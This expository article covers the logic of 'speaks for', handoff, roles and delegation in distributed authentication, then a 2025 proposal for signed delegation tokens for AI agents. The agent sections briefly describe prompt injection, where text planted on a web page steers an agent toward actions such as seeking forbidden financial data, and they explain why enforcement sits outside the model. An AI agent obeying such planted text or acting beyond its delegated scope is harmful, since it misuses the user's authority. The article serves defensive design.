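# The "speaks for" logic of delegation and authenticated delegation to AI agents

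## Principals, statements and the "speaks for" relation

In computer security, one party in a network, A, "speaks for" another, B, if others may treat every statement A makes as also made by B. A cryptographic key can speak for its owner, and a member can speak for a group. Researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation built a logic around this relation in the early 1990s to work out who is responsible for a request that reaches a server through several machines. AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, now raise much the same question. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed signed tokens that let a person delegate limited authority to an AI agent. They do not cite the logic, but it offers a precise way to state what such a token proves about who may act for whom, and on what assumptions.

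### Requests, channels and keys

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) starts from the access control model, in which every object, such as a file or a device, has a guard called a reference monitor that grants or refuses each request. The guard has to determine who made the request (authentication) and whether that party is allowed to make it (authorization). To authorize a request, the guard usually consults an access control list, which names the principals allowed to perform each operation on the object.

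Authentication is easy on a single computer because the operating system carries every request and tracks which user each running program belongs to. No single system does this across a network. In the paper's main example, a person logs in to a workstation and runs an accounting program, which sends a request to a file server on another machine. The request involves two machines, two operating systems, two programs and two communication links. The file server receives only a string of bits on the last link, and it may not trust all of these components equally.

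A principal is anything that can make a statement or have access to something: a person, a machine, a key, a group, a role, or a combination of these. A channel is a principal that delivers statements to a computer directly, such as the wire from a terminal or a key that signs messages. A person is never a channel, because whatever a person tells a computer goes through keystrokes, wires and programs. The computer must therefore infer what a person has requested from the statements it receives on a channel.

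Digital signatures make a key usable as a channel. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key, and nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. Signing a message with the private key produces bits that anyone with the public key can check. Someone without the private key cannot produce bits that pass. When a message s passes the check under the public key K, the server may write "K says s". A signed statement of this kind is a certificate. It can be stored anywhere, secure or not, and a reader can check it while the signer is offline.

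### The rules for "says"

The logic deals in statements. Some are simple, like "read file foo", which Lampson and colleagues interpret as "it would be a good thing to read file foo", so that even a command can be true or false. Others combine statements with ∧ (and), ⊃ (implies) or ≡ (is equivalent to), or have the form "A says s" or "A ⇒ B", where ⇒ is the sign for "speaks for". Writing ⊢ s means that s is an axiom or that the axioms prove it. Four rules govern statements:

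- **S1.** If s is an instance of a theorem of ordinary propositional logic, then ⊢ s.
- **S2.** If ⊢ s and ⊢ (s ⊃ s′), then ⊢ s′. This is the usual step from premises to conclusion.
- **S3.** ⊢ (A says s ∧ A says (s ⊃ s′)) ⊃ A says s′. The same step is valid inside what a principal says.
- **S4.** If ⊢ s, then ⊢ A says s, for every principal A. Every principal says every theorem.

S4 covers theorems only. That a certain file exists may be true, but it does not follow that every principal says so.

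The word "says" is also weaker than in ordinary speech. "A says s" means that we may proceed as though A had made the statement s, even if A is absent or has never seen s. In another respect it is stronger, because S1, S3 and S4 commit a principal to everything that follows from its statements. A principal that says something contradictory therefore says every statement. For any statement t, "false ⊃ t" is a theorem, so A says (false ⊃ t) by S4, and if A says false, S3 yields A says t. Both later disputes in this section depend on this result.

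For principals, the logic needs a notion of joint statement. A ∧ B is the principal that says exactly what A and B both say:

(A ∧ B) says s ≡ (A says s) ∧ (B says s)  (P1)

Equal principals say the same things (P3). "Speaks for" then has a one-line definition:

(A ⇒ B) ≡ (A = A ∧ B)  (P7)

A speaks for B when a statement signed by both A and B is equivalent to one signed by A alone. It follows that B says whatever A says (P8), the property that gives the relation its name. To prove this, suppose A ⇒ B and A says s. By P7, A is the same principal as A ∧ B, so by P3, (A ∧ B) says s. By P1, B says s.

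P7 defines A ⇒ B as A = A ∧ B, which is stronger than P8 requires. In the more mathematical companion paper, *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), Abadi, Burrows and colleagues mention a weaker relation that holds whenever B says everything A says, and they observe that it would often suffice. But P7 makes it easy to prove two useful properties. The relation is transitive, because if A = A ∧ B and B = B ∧ C, then A = A ∧ B ∧ C = A ∧ C, so a chain of "speaks for" relations can be reduced to a single one. It also extends to joint statements, because if A ⇒ B, then A ∧ C ⇒ B ∧ C. Lampson and colleagues need both properties for a file whose access control list requires a joint request from a member of their research center and a manager. One key speaks for Abadi, who belongs to the center, and another speaks for Burrows, who is a manager, so two requests signed separately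 with these keys together count as the required joint request.

Abadi and colleagues treat the access control list for an operation as a set of formulas of the form "A controls s". This formula stands for (A says s) ⊃ s and expresses trust in A about s. If B controls s and A ⇒ B, then A controls s, so a list can name a group without listing each member.

### Handoff

None of the rules so far lets a principal create a new "speaks for" fact. Lampson and colleagues supply that power with the handoff axiom:

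(A says (B ⇒ A)) ⊃ (B ⇒ A)  (P10)

Under the handoff rule, if A states that B speaks for A, the logic accepts the statement as true. The justification is that B could instead ask A to repeat each of B's statements, which would have the same effect if A is competent and reachable, so handoff only saves A from having to repeat them.

In practice the statement often comes from someone already entitled to speak for A, and for that case there is a theorem, the handoff rule:

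((A′ ⇒ A) ∧ A′ says (B ⇒ A)) ⊃ (B ⇒ A)  (P11)

The proof uses P8 with "B ⇒ A" as the statement. Since A′ speaks for A and A′ says (B ⇒ A), A says (B ⇒ A). B ⇒ A then follows from P10. A proof like this and the signed statements it starts from make up B's credentials for A.

### A certificate, line by line

Suppose a server receives a request to read the file foo, signed with a key Ka that it has never seen. The request comes with a certificate from a certification authority, an organization that vouches for which key belongs to whom. Call the authority CA and its key Kca. The server can reason as follows.

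1. Kca ⇒ CA. *Assumed: this is the authority's key.*
2. CA ⇒ Alice. *Assumed: the authority may speak for Alice.*
3. Kca says (Ka ⇒ Alice). *The certificate passes the signature check under Kca.*
4. Ka says "read foo". *The request passes the check under Ka.*
5. Kca ⇒ Alice. *From 1 and 2, by transitivity.*
6. Ka ⇒ Alice. *From 5 and 3, by the handoff rule.*
7. Alice says "read foo". *From 6 and 4, by P8.*

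If the access control list lets Alice read foo, the server grants the request.

Line 2 is a strong assumption because it lets the authority say anything in Alice's name, when its job is only to say which key is hers. Abadi and colleagues, who do without the general handoff axiom, use the weaker assumption CA controls (Ka ⇒ Alice) in their version of the example. Lines 1 and 3 give CA says (Ka ⇒ Alice), and the definition of "controls" then gives line 6 directly. This is less of a gain in safety than it looks, because a server that trusts the authority about every key Alice might have will also believe a certificate for a key that the authority made up for itself. A dishonest authority can still impersonate Alice, though it has to sign a false certificate to do so.

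The conclusion also depends on conditions that appear nowhere in the seven lines:

- The server got Kca from a reliable source. No certificate signed with Kca can establish this.
- The authority is honest, and it checked that Ka was Alice's before signing.
- Only the authority can use the private key that matches Kca, and only Alice the one that matches Ka.
- Nobody can forge signatures under the scheme in use.
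- Each string of bits decodes into one statement and no other.
- The server's hardware, operating system and checking program work properly.
- The certificate is still valid, and the request is fresh rather than a copy of an old one.

The logic is weakest in its treatment of time. Abadi and colleagues leave out timestamps and lifetimes, so nothing in their logic distinguishes a new request from a replayed one. Lampson and colleagues handle time informally by giving each premise a lifetime and letting the conclusion expire as soon as any premise does. They also describe a way to revoke a certificate early. The authority, which can stay offline, signs a long-lived statement that Ka and an online service O jointly speak for Alice, and O issues short-lived statements that Ka speaks for O. While Ka ⇒ O holds, Ka is the same principal as Ka ∧ O, so Ka alone speaks for Alice. If O stops renewing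 its statements, Ka can no longer speak for Alice alone once the last one expires. An attacker who captures O can delay a revocation but cannot use O to certify a new key for Alice.

### Is handoff too strong?

In a footnote, Lampson and colleagues say that they adopt axiom P10 "for simplicity" and that it would be better to assume only some instances of it, because the general axiom is too powerful, for example when A is a group.

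If group membership is treated as a case of "speaks for", the handoff axiom lets any member admit anyone. Suppose Carol is a member of the group Staff, so that Carol ⇒ Staff, and Carol says (Dave ⇒ Staff). By the axiom, Dave ⇒ Staff, and Dave can then admit others. Abadi and colleagues give this reason for leaving the axiom out of the 1993 calculus.

The original defense of handoff applies to Carol up to a point, since she could always pass on Dave's requests as her own. Dave's credentials also depend on hers and lapse if she leaves. But most organizations would want to distinguish a member who relays an outsider's requests from one who can enroll the outsider, and they cannot do so if P10 is a general axiom.

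The semantics poses a second difficulty. Abadi and colleagues interpret the logic with possible worlds: in each world, a principal regards certain worlds as possible and says whatever is true in all of them. "A ⇒ B" compares the two principals across the whole model, so it is true in every world or in none. C therefore says (A ⇒ B) only if A ⇒ B is already true or C regards no world as possible, in which case C says every statement, including contradictions. Handoff requires a principal to create a delegation by declaring it, but under this semantics a consistent principal can only report one that already holds.

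Abadi's later work took up the question of which axioms one can safely add. A set of slides by Abadi, in *Calculi for Access Control*, lists handoff as an optional extra beside another candidate, s ⊃ (A says s), according to which every principal says every truth. The second candidate has an ugly consequence in ordinary logic:

(A says s) ⊃ (s ∨ (A says false))

Suppose A says s and s is false. Then "not s" is true, so A also says "not s" and has contradicted itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one false statement, however trivial, would count as A requesting everything. This is an objection to the second axiom, not to handoff, but it shows that a rule for "says" can seem harmless and still make an access control system useless.

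The argument needs the principle that every statement is either true or false. Constructive logic, which accepts a statement only on evidence for it, does not assume that principle. Abadi (2006), in *Access Control in a Core Calculus of Dependency*, wrote that the handoff axiom had had an "unclear status" despite its central role, and derived it as a theorem of a constructive logic. The logic comes from a small programming language for tracking which results depend on which inputs. In this logic, B ⇒ A is shorthand for "for every statement X, if B says X then A says X". Suppose A says (B ⇒ A), and B says X. The conclusion to prove, "A says X", is about what A says, so the rules allow A's own statements as premises. B ⇒ A is one of them, and applying it to "B says X" gives "A says X".

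The other axiom, s ⊃ (A says s), is a theorem of the same logic, but there it no longer has the unwanted consequence. Abadi also proved that if every statement B makes is replaced with something trivially true, any conclusion about principals unrelated to B still follows, which limits B's influence. Garg and Abadi, in *A Modal Deconstruction of Access Control Logics*, later translated a logic with "says" and "speaks for" into a standard modal logic, and used the translation to define "speaks for" without the phrase "for every statement X".

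This answers the objection that handoff is an arbitrary addition. It does not solve the problem of Carol and Dave, because the 2006 theorem covers every principal, including groups. If Carol speaks for Staff without restriction, she can still enroll anyone she likes.

### Restricting the relation

The more promising remedy is to limit what a principal can say on another's behalf. Lampson and colleagues briefly suggest relations such as "speaks for reads", for which P8 holds only when s is a request to read a file, and "speaks for file foo", which covers only statements about that file. They can get a similar effect from roles, which let a principal act with reduced authority. They add in a footnote that the handoff axiom may be more acceptable if its conclusion is restricted in this way. Carol could then admit Dave to Staff for read requests only.

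Restricting Carol's own membership seems better still. If she speaks for Staff only on requests to read and write files, her statement "Dave ⇒ Staff" does not count as a statement by the group, so the handoff does not take place.

*An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains* (Howell and Kotz, 1999) turned the sketch into a full calculus. In its motivating example, Alice has access to a database and wants to share part of it with Bob at another institution, and Bob wants to share some of that part with Charlie. With access control lists, the institution that runs the database must know both Bob and Charlie, and each person who passes access on must be able to edit its lists, which some people find so cumbersome that they share passwords instead.

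Their relation is "B speaks for A regarding T", where T is a set of statements: if s is in T and B says s, then A says s. If T contains every statement, this is the original "speaks for" relation. If Charlie speaks for Bob regarding S, and Bob speaks for Alice regarding T, then Charlie speaks for Alice regarding at least the statements in both S and T. The theorem sets no upper limit, so a chain of delegations may pass on more. Access control lists and expiry need no separate treatment. An entry in an access control list becomes the first delegation in such a chain. A request can include the time at which it is to take effect, so T can be limited to requests for, say, Friday afternoons.

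In the calculus, restricting a delegation to a set of statements T can unexpectedly fail to limit it. Howell and Kotz interpret "regarding T" by ignoring all differences between possible worlds except those that concern statements in T. Two worlds that agree on whether s is true also agree on whether "not s" is true, so authority over s brings authority over "not s", even if nobody meant to grant it. Suppose Alice lets a program speak for her regarding only the statement "read foo", and the program says false. A principal that says false says everything, so the program says both "read foo" and "not read foo". Both are within its authority, so Alice says both. This contradiction means that she also says everything, including "delete every file".

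Howell and Kotz consider three solutions. The first is to give up S3, so that principals no longer say everything that follows from their statements, but they think this would cripple the logic. The second is to stop principals from contradicting themselves, which is hard to enforce across a network, though a server might ignore negative statements. The third is to keep negative statements out of T and switch to the weaker relation, in which "regarding T" means only that A says every statement in T that B says. This third option blocks the example. A program that says false still makes Alice say "read foo", which she allowed, but the relation does not pass the contradiction on to her.

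The danger is easy to miss because a system can avoid it by accident. In *A Formal Semantics for SPKI*, Howell and Kotz (2000) applied their calculus to the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), at the time an experimental internet standard for certificates that grant limited permissions. In their judgment, SPKI avoids the danger because its permissions are lists of things the holder may do, with no way to write "not". If the certificates or the permissions could contain negative statements, the restrictions would become meaningless. The paper also discusses which extensions of the standard its semantics supports and which it gives reason to avoid.

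## Roles, delegation and the decision to grant access

Limiting "speaks for" to a set of statements is one way to delegate only part of one's authority. Lampson and colleagues chose another for the system they built. They kept the unrestricted relation but defined weaker principals, such as "Alice as User". Alice can let a program speak for "Alice as User" without giving it her full authority.

### Roles

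The weaker principals depend on quoting. B|A, pronounced "B quoting A", is the principal that makes a statement whenever B reports that A makes it:

(B|A) says s ≡ B says (A says s)  (P2)

B may be mistaken or lying. Quoting is monotonic, which means that if B ⇒ B′ and A ⇒ A′, then B|A ⇒ B′|A′. Most of the derivations below use this property.

A role, such as User or Admin, is itself a principal, and A acts in a role by quoting it. For every R in a designated set of roles:

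A as R = A|R  (R1)

A ⇒ A as R  (R2)

By R2, A has at least the authority of A as R. An access control list that names "Alice as Admin" therefore also grants access to Alice acting in no role, while a list that names only Alice denies access to Alice as Admin. Even as Admin, Alice has less authority than she does acting in no role. A careful administrator works as "Alice as User" most of the day and switches to "Alice as Admin" when a task requires it.

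Lampson and colleagues assume R2 only for roles. If A ⇒ A|B held for every B, each request A made would also count as A's report of a request by B. Even with this restriction, anything A says without adopting a role counts as said in every role, so A has to be careful about what it says without one.

Anyone may adopt any role. An outsider can call herself "Eve as Admin", but this gains her nothing unless an access control list grants access to that principal. Abadi and colleagues point out that consistently swapping two role names in all the lists would also swap the effects of adopting those roles. Once A adopts role R, A as R cannot regain the full authority of A on its own, so roles are suitable for running software that the user does not trust.

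### Programs as roles

For a machine, following a set of rules amounts to running a program, so a program can serve as a role. A node N (a machine with its operating system) could use the program's entire code as the name of the role, but in practice it uses a digest I, a short value computed from the code by a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. People cannot read digests, and every new version of a program has a different one, so someone entitled to speak for the program's name P signs a certificate that I ⇒ P. By monotonicity, N as I ⇒ N as P, so access control lists need to mention only P.

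To load a program securely, N computes the digest of the file it has fetched, checks the certificate, starts a process and hands off the authority of N as P to that process. N doesn't need to show the certificate to anyone else, because a server that trusts N to run P must already trust N's claim to be running it. Lampson and colleagues suggest using the same method against viruses. An authority certifies the digests of vetted programs as members of a group, trustedSW, and N runs everything else as "N as unknown", a principal that few access control lists would admit. The digest only identifies the code, so N relies on whoever signed the certificate to judge whether the code is safe to run.

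### Delegation with two consents

A handoff gives away all of a principal's authority, and the resulting request no longer shows who acted. Delegation in the logic keeps both names. "B for A" is B acting on behalf of A, and its basic axiom is:

A ∧ B|A ⇒ B for A  (D1)

If A makes a statement and B quotes A as making it, then B for A makes it too. "For" is also monotonic and distributes over ∧ (D2). D1 is of little use by itself, because A would have to repeat every request. Two statements remove that need:

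1. A says (B|A ⇒ B for A). *A delegates to B.*
2. B|A says (B|A ⇒ B for A). *B accepts, quoting A.*
3. (A ∧ B|A) says (B|A ⇒ B for A). *From 1 and 2, by P1.*
4. B|A ⇒ B for A. *From 3 and D1, by the handoff rule.*

From then on, when B quotes A as requesting something, the request comes from B for A.

B has to quote A because a single machine may act for many people and also for itself. If the delegation were B ⇒ B for A, everything B said for itself would also count as said on A's behalf.

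Delegation requires A's consent because B could otherwise claim to act for anyone. It also requires B's consent because B for A may have access that A lacks. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a user is allowed to run a certain file but not read it. A file server lets a trusted machine read the file for the user, on the understanding that the machine will only run it. Such a request relies on the trust placed in the machine, and Lampson and colleagues do not want the machine to extend that trust by accident. Their system can accept an ordinary handoff automatically, but a program must accept a delegation explicitly.

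"For" can also be defined from quoting. Imagine a delegation server D that quotes A whenever one of A's authorized delegates does. Then:

B for A = B|A ∧ D|A  (D5)

A ⇒ D|A  (D6)

D1 is now a theorem, because A ∧ B|A ⇒ D|A ∧ B|A. Nobody has to run D, and Abadi and colleagues remark that it is perhaps better as a fiction, since nobody can then attack it. The definition has a consequence that they call somewhat surprising:

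B|A ∧ (C for A) ⇒ B for A

"B for A says s" does not quite prove that A delegated to B. Suppose A has delegated to C and never to B. If C requests something on A's behalf, and B quotes A as making the same request, then B for A makes it as well. A server whose access list includes B for A would grant the request. The damage is limited, because a delegate of A's did ask for the same thing.

In a chain of delegation, "C for (B for A)" speaks for "(C for B) for A", but the converse does not hold. In the second form, C need not have checked that B is a delegate of A, or even that A exists.

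### Other meanings of delegation

Abadi and colleagues call delegation "a fairly ill-defined term" and compare several readings. In the simplest, A gives B all of A's rights. In another, A gives B only some of them, such as the right to read certain files. The service doesn't check whether B is a suitable delegate in either case. They prefer a design in which the decision to grant access can depend on the identities of both A and B, so that a file server can refuse a workstation known to be malicious even if a legitimate user has logged in to it.

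Abadi and colleagues also compare the evidence the server gets in each case. If A issues no certificate and B signs "A says r", the server learns that B|A says r and must decide whether B's claim is enough. With a delegation certificate from A, the server can conclude that B for A says r. A could also issue a certificate containing B's name and a new delegation key, which B would then use to sign requests. The server would never authenticate B directly and would have only A's certificate as evidence that B was involved. Abadi and colleagues write the resulting principal as "A on B" but decide against using it, because a request from A on B might fail where one from B for A would succeed, and the requester would have to work out which form to use.

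None of this determines which rights a delegate should have. How freely A delegates depends on what the access control lists allow delegates to do, and the people who write those lists rely on their own understanding of delegation. Abadi and colleagues concluded in the conference version of the calculus that the meaning of delegation is "purely conventional"; in the 1993 version, they called it "a matter of policy or convention".

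### From login to file access

The 1992 paper's main example combines all these operators. The user is bwl, and the workstation, WS, runs the operating system Taos. The program, Accounting, sends a file server a request to read the file foo. The file's access control list has the entry "(SRC-node as Accounting) for bwl", where SRC-node is a group of approved machines.

Kws is the workstation's permanent key and Kbwl is the user's. At startup, the workstation creates a node key, Kn, for the operating system it has just loaded. At login, it creates a temporary login session key, Kl. C is a secure channel from the workstation to the server, and C|pr is the part of it that carries messages from the process running Accounting. The server relies on five statements:

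1. Kws says (Kn ⇒ Kws as Taos). *Signed at startup.*
2. Kbwl says ((Kn ∧ Kl)|Kbwl ⇒ Kn for Kbwl). *Signed at login.*
3. Kl says (Kn ⇒ Kl). *Signed at login and renewed during the session.*
4. Kn|Kbwl says (C|pr ⇒ ((Kws as Taos) as Accounting) for Kbwl). *Sent over C.*
5. C|pr says "read foo". *The request.*

Line 2 is a delegation to two keys jointly. The user's own key is available only for a moment, while she types a password or inserts a smart card, so this delegation has to last for the whole session. A long-lived delegation would be dangerous if someone broke into the workstation after she had left. Line 3 limits the danger by means of the joint authority rule, which also underlies the early revocation of certificates:

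((A′ ∧ B ⇒ A) ∧ (B ⇒ A′)) ⊃ (B ⇒ A)  (P12)

If A′ and B jointly speak for A, and B speaks for A′, then B alone can speak for A. In the example, B is Kn|Kbwl, A′ is Kl|Kbwl and A is Kn for Kbwl. Once the workstation accepts the delegation, line 2 gives Kn|Kbwl ∧ Kl|Kbwl ⇒ Kn for Kbwl, because quoting distributes over ∧. Line 3 gives Kn|Kbwl ⇒ Kl|Kbwl. By P12, Kn|Kbwl ⇒ Kn for Kbwl, but only while line 3 remains valid.

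When the user logs out, the workstation erases the private half of Kl and can no longer renew line 3. Its authority to act for her ends when the current certificate expires, at most about 30 minutes later. An intruder who takes over the workstation before then can still use that authority. Lampson and colleagues advise also erasing the node key at logout where this is a realistic risk.

By the result just derived, line 4 is a statement by Kn for Kbwl. Line 1 and monotonicity make it a statement by (Kws as Taos) for Kbwl. By R2, that principal speaks for the same principal with the added role Accounting, so the handoff rule gives C|pr ⇒ ((Kws as Taos) as Accounting) for Kbwl. Certificates for the two permanent keys replace Kws with WS and Kbwl with bwl, and a membership certificate states that WS as Taos ⇒ SRC-node. The request therefore comes from (SRC-node as Accounting) for bwl, as the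 list requires. That list entry would not admit bwl running a text editor, or running Accounting on an unapproved machine.

Other delegations in the system also last about 30 minutes, and the delegate must ask for a new certificate each time. This is a problem for jobs that should keep running after the user logs out. Lampson and colleagues propose a highly available service that would renew the credentials of jobs the user had selected, but they had not worked out the details.

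These checks took little time even in 1992. When a machine first received a request from a new principal, it made one 2.5-millisecond remote call to fetch the credentials and spent 15 milliseconds on each certificate it had not checked before. It then kept the result, which a process could look up again in a few dozen instructions. Renewing one certificate every half hour took less than 0.001% of the processor's time.

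### Comparing a request with a list

The server's last task is to decide whether the requester speaks for some entry on the list. This is harder than checking credentials, which arrive with their proof, because here the server has to find the proof itself. Lampson and colleagues therefore restrict the form of entries and requesters. Each consists of one or more chains joined by ∧. A chain is a series of principals joined by "for", and each of these is a simple name or key, possibly with roles attached by "as". The premises may only relate simple names or keys to each other, or roles to roles. The algorithm is then:

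1. Grant the request if the requester speaks for at least one entry.
2. The requester speaks for an entry if, for each chain in the entry, some chain in the requester speaks for it.
3. One chain speaks for another if they have the same length and each principal in the first speaks for the one in the same position in the second.
4. A principal in roles speaks for another if its name speaks for the other's name and each of its roles speaks for one of the other's roles.
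5. A name or role speaks for another if they are the same or a series of premises leads from one to the other.

In step 4, every role of the requester needs a counterpart in the entry because each role reduces the requester's authority. Extra roles in the entry do no harm.

Applied strictly, these rules would reject the paper's own example. The premise WS as Taos ⇒ SRC-node has a role on its left side, which the restricted form does not allow. This is easily fixed by making WS itself a member of the group and writing the entry as "(SRC-node as Taos as Accounting) for bwl". But the example shows that the restrictions exclude policies people would naturally write.

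Excluding a particular person is also difficult. Jim may have several names or keys. Certificates are also kept in insecure storage, so failing to find one that puts him in a group does not prove that he is outside it.

### How hard the decision is

The 1993 calculus explains why some such restriction is needed. Abadi and colleagues treat principals as an algebra with two operations, conjunction (∧) and quoting (|). Order and repetition don't matter in a conjunction. Quoting is associative, so C|(B|A) = (C|B)|A, and it distributes over ∧ on both sides. They considered adding the rule A|A = A, which would let a request pass through several machines of a trusted group without losing authority. They rejected it, partly because a joint request by A and B would then also count as B quoting A and as A quoting B, which would make access decisions more complicated.

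Their possible-worlds semantics fits this algebra well. Each principal is a relation from worlds to the worlds that principal considers possible, A ∧ B is the union of the two relations, and B|A follows B's relation and then A's. The axioms are sound, meaning everything they prove is true in every such model, but they are incomplete, since some formulas that are true in every model have no proof. In his later slides, Abadi judged that this kind of semantics gives little insight into the meaning of authority, though it is sometimes useful.

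No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of the calculus is valid. Access decisions are a special case, in which the system must determine whether the requester speaks for an entry on the access control list, given premises of the form P ⇒ G, where G is a simple name. If principals use only ∧, the premises are simple if-then rules, and the problem is tractable. If they use only quoting, the problem is also tractable, because it resembles checking whether a grammar generates a sentence, with the premises as the grammar's rules and a requester such as C|B|A as the sentence. If they use both operations, the problem requires exponential time, according to a proof that Abadi and colleagues sketched but did not print.

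For the restricted form, they proved that the algorithm grants a request exactly when it follows from the list and the premises in every model of the kind just described. Exponential growth can still come only from rewriting entries with ∧ nested inside "for" or "as", which they expected to be rare. Garg and Abadi later showed that several logics with "says", "speaks for" and combined principals can be decided in memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. But those logics leave out quoting and "for", so the result does not cover delegation as described here.

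### Taos in daily use

In 1994, Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, in *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, reported on a year of daily use of the system by nearly 80 researchers and staff. They simplified the logic by adding an axiom: if A says that B|A ⇒ B for A, then it is true. The proof therefore no longer includes B's formal acceptance. In practice B still has to act. A's program calls a procedure named Delegate, and B's program must call Claim before it can use the authority.

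A theorem connects the logic to the data that machines exchange in Taos. Taos encodes credentials as nested expressions, and a simple procedure extracts two principals, Q and P, from each expression. The theorem states that the signed assertions inside the expression imply Q ⇒ P. Taos can therefore check credentials by parsing them and verifying signatures, without constructing a proof. The theorem applies to the credential format and does not show that the program code is correct.

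Signing was much slower than checking. One signature took 248 milliseconds, and a user's delegation to a user on another machine took 671 milliseconds. The first authenticated call from an ordinary login session took 143 milliseconds, or 276 milliseconds if the credentials included a further delegation.

The year of use tested some parts of the design more thoroughly than others. The most heavily used application, a file system called Echo, relied on login sessions, roles and secure program loading, but not on general delegation from one principal to another. The machines lacked the firmware to generate a node key securely, so Taos only imitated secure startup. It also sent requests unsigned, because encryption in software was too slow.

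Existing programs expected a simple user name, so Taos reduced "WS for Bob" to "Bob", which discarded the delegate's identity. Wobber and colleagues note that Taos could easily add a check at that point on whether the delegate is trustworthy.

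## The 2025 proposal for delegating authority to AI agents

When an AI agent logs in to a website with its user's password, the website, like the older programs on Taos, cannot tell the agent from the user, and its records attribute everything the agent does to the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving agents their own credentials, tied to the user's.

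One of their examples is an agent that books a holiday. It can search the web without anyone's permission, but it needs some authority to read the user's calendar or buy a ticket. The user could type credit card details and a budget into the prompt. The agent would then stay within budget only as long as the model followed instructions, and text planted on a web page might override those instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. South and colleagues prefer that the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit.

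In their proposal, anyone who deals with an agent should be able to verify three things:

1. The other party is an AI agent.
2. It acts on behalf of a specific human user.
3. It has the permissions it needs for the specific actions it attempts.

Current methods give the other party little of this information. A user can tell an agent what not to do, and the company that runs the agent can block certain websites, but neither restriction is visible to the service the agent is using. South and colleagues imagine a physician's text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the whole patient record, including a video with a specialist's spoken assessment, and the agent produces a diagnosis without the video. If the credentials had stated the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked for a human to review the recording.

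### OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect

The proposal extends two web protocols. One of them, OAuth 2.0, lets a user give one online service limited access to her account at another. For example, a user may want a calendar service to read her itinerary from an airline. She approves this with the airline, and the airline's authorization server issues the calendar service an access token to present with its requests. The calendar service never receives her airline password, and its access can continue while she is offline.

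OpenID Connect adds login to OAuth. An OpenID Provider, run by a company such as Google, checks who the user is and issues an ID token, a signed record that other websites accept as evidence of her identity. A website can also take the token back to the provider to learn more about her. South and colleagues want services to be able to look up AI agents in the same way.

Under the 2025 proposal, authorizing an AI agent is much the same in principle as authorizing a calendar application. But an agent can take a much wider range of actions, and it chooses them as it goes, so the proposal's tokens would record more about the agent and its limits.

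### From login to delegation token

The process has four steps:

1. The user logs in to the OpenID Provider.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider as her delegate. The company that supplies the agent could do this automatically when she creates it.
3. The user issues a delegation token, which authorizes the agent to carry out certain tasks.
4. The agent presents its tokens to a service, which checks them before granting access and can ask the provider to confirm them.

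Three tokens are involved:

- **User's ID token.** This is the ordinary OpenID Connect token. It contains information about the user, and the provider signs it.
- **Agent-ID token.** This describes the agent. It may contain only a unique identifier, or also the system's documentation, capabilities, limitations and relationships to other AI systems. In an appendix, the OpenID Provider issues it.
- **Delegation token.** This contains references to the other two tokens, such as their digests, along with the scope of the delegation. It should also contain an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it. It may summarize the agent's goal and give an address for logging what the agent does. The user signs it.

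South and colleagues are inconsistent about who issues the delegation token. In the main description, the user signs it, which prevents forgery and shows that she knowingly granted the privileges listed. In the appendix on identifiers, the OpenID Provider issues it. OpenID Connect does not require users to have signing keys, so if users are to sign, someone has to supply them with keys and tell services which public key belongs to whom. The paper does not explain how. If the provider signs instead, services have to trust its claim that the user agreed.

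A genuine token can also end up with the wrong software. South and colleagues take this threat from earlier work on identifiers for AI systems, in which an attacker attaches a legitimate identifier to an unauthorized system. That work proposed a signature covering both the identifier and the system's output, but even a harmless edit to the output invalidates the signature. South and colleagues expect OpenID Connect's existing restrictions on who may use a token, and where, to give some further protection.

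Two agents that meet online may be registered with different providers, and each has to verify the other. When agent A1 presents its credentials to agent A2, A2 asks A1's provider to confirm them. That provider answers only parties it can identify, so A2 shows its own Agent-ID token, which A1's provider checks with A2's provider. A1 then verifies A2 in the same way.

### Limits on resources

A signed delegation is of little use unless its scope is clear. A user can limit an agent's tasks ("draft a financial report") or the resources it may use, such as files, databases and tools. South and colleagues base enforcement on resources because these are usually easy to list and a conventional program can check the rules the same way every time. If a rule makes a directory read-only for the agent, the system can refuse every attempt to write to it, regardless of what the agent has read.

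Programmers write such rules in structured permission languages, for example XACML. The rules can become very long, they differ from one system to another, and they describe open-ended tasks badly. Plain English is better for tasks, and anyone can write it. But a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts, and an attacker may manipulate the language model that interprets it. South and colleagues therefore treat natural-language instructions as guidance for the agent and leave enforcement to the structured rules. A language model can still help to write the rules:

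1. The user writes that the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not have access to financial folders.
2. A language model turns this into a formal policy that lists the projectAlpha resources and denies access to "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

The model has no part in enforcing the finished policy, so if malicious text later leads the agent to look for financial data, the system still blocks access. However, the policy does not protect files the agent is allowed to change. An agent with write access to projectAlpha could still ruin the project's documents.

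No policy foresees every case, so South and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for human approval to use any resource the policy neither allows nor forbids. They warn that users who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

The same method can pass limits from one agent to another. In the proposal's example, Alice is an AI agent for project management and Bob is one for accounting. A user asks Alice in plain English for some financial data. Alice forwards the request to Bob with a description of what the user has authorized. Bob replies with a structured version of that authorization, which specifies read-only access to the dataset "transactions2025", limited to the columns for total amount and vendor name. The system logs this reply, and either the user or Alice approves it.

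The log gives an auditor a definite record to compare with Bob's later actions. The approval is the weak point. If Alice approves Bob's version, one language model has checked another's reading of an English sentence, and nothing in the example guarantees that this version stays within what the user meant.

### The legal argument and the objections

South and colleagues also see a legal use for delegation tokens. Agency law determines when people are liable for what others do on their behalf. Under its doctrine of apparent authority, someone can be liable even for an act they never authorized, if a reasonable outsider would have thought they had. It is unclear how this doctrine applies to AI agents, although a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for information that its chatbot provided. With a delegation token, an outsider could check an agent's authority instead of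 judging by appearances. This would help settle disputes over whether the user authorized an agent, but would help less with disputes over who is liable when an agent misuses authority it had.

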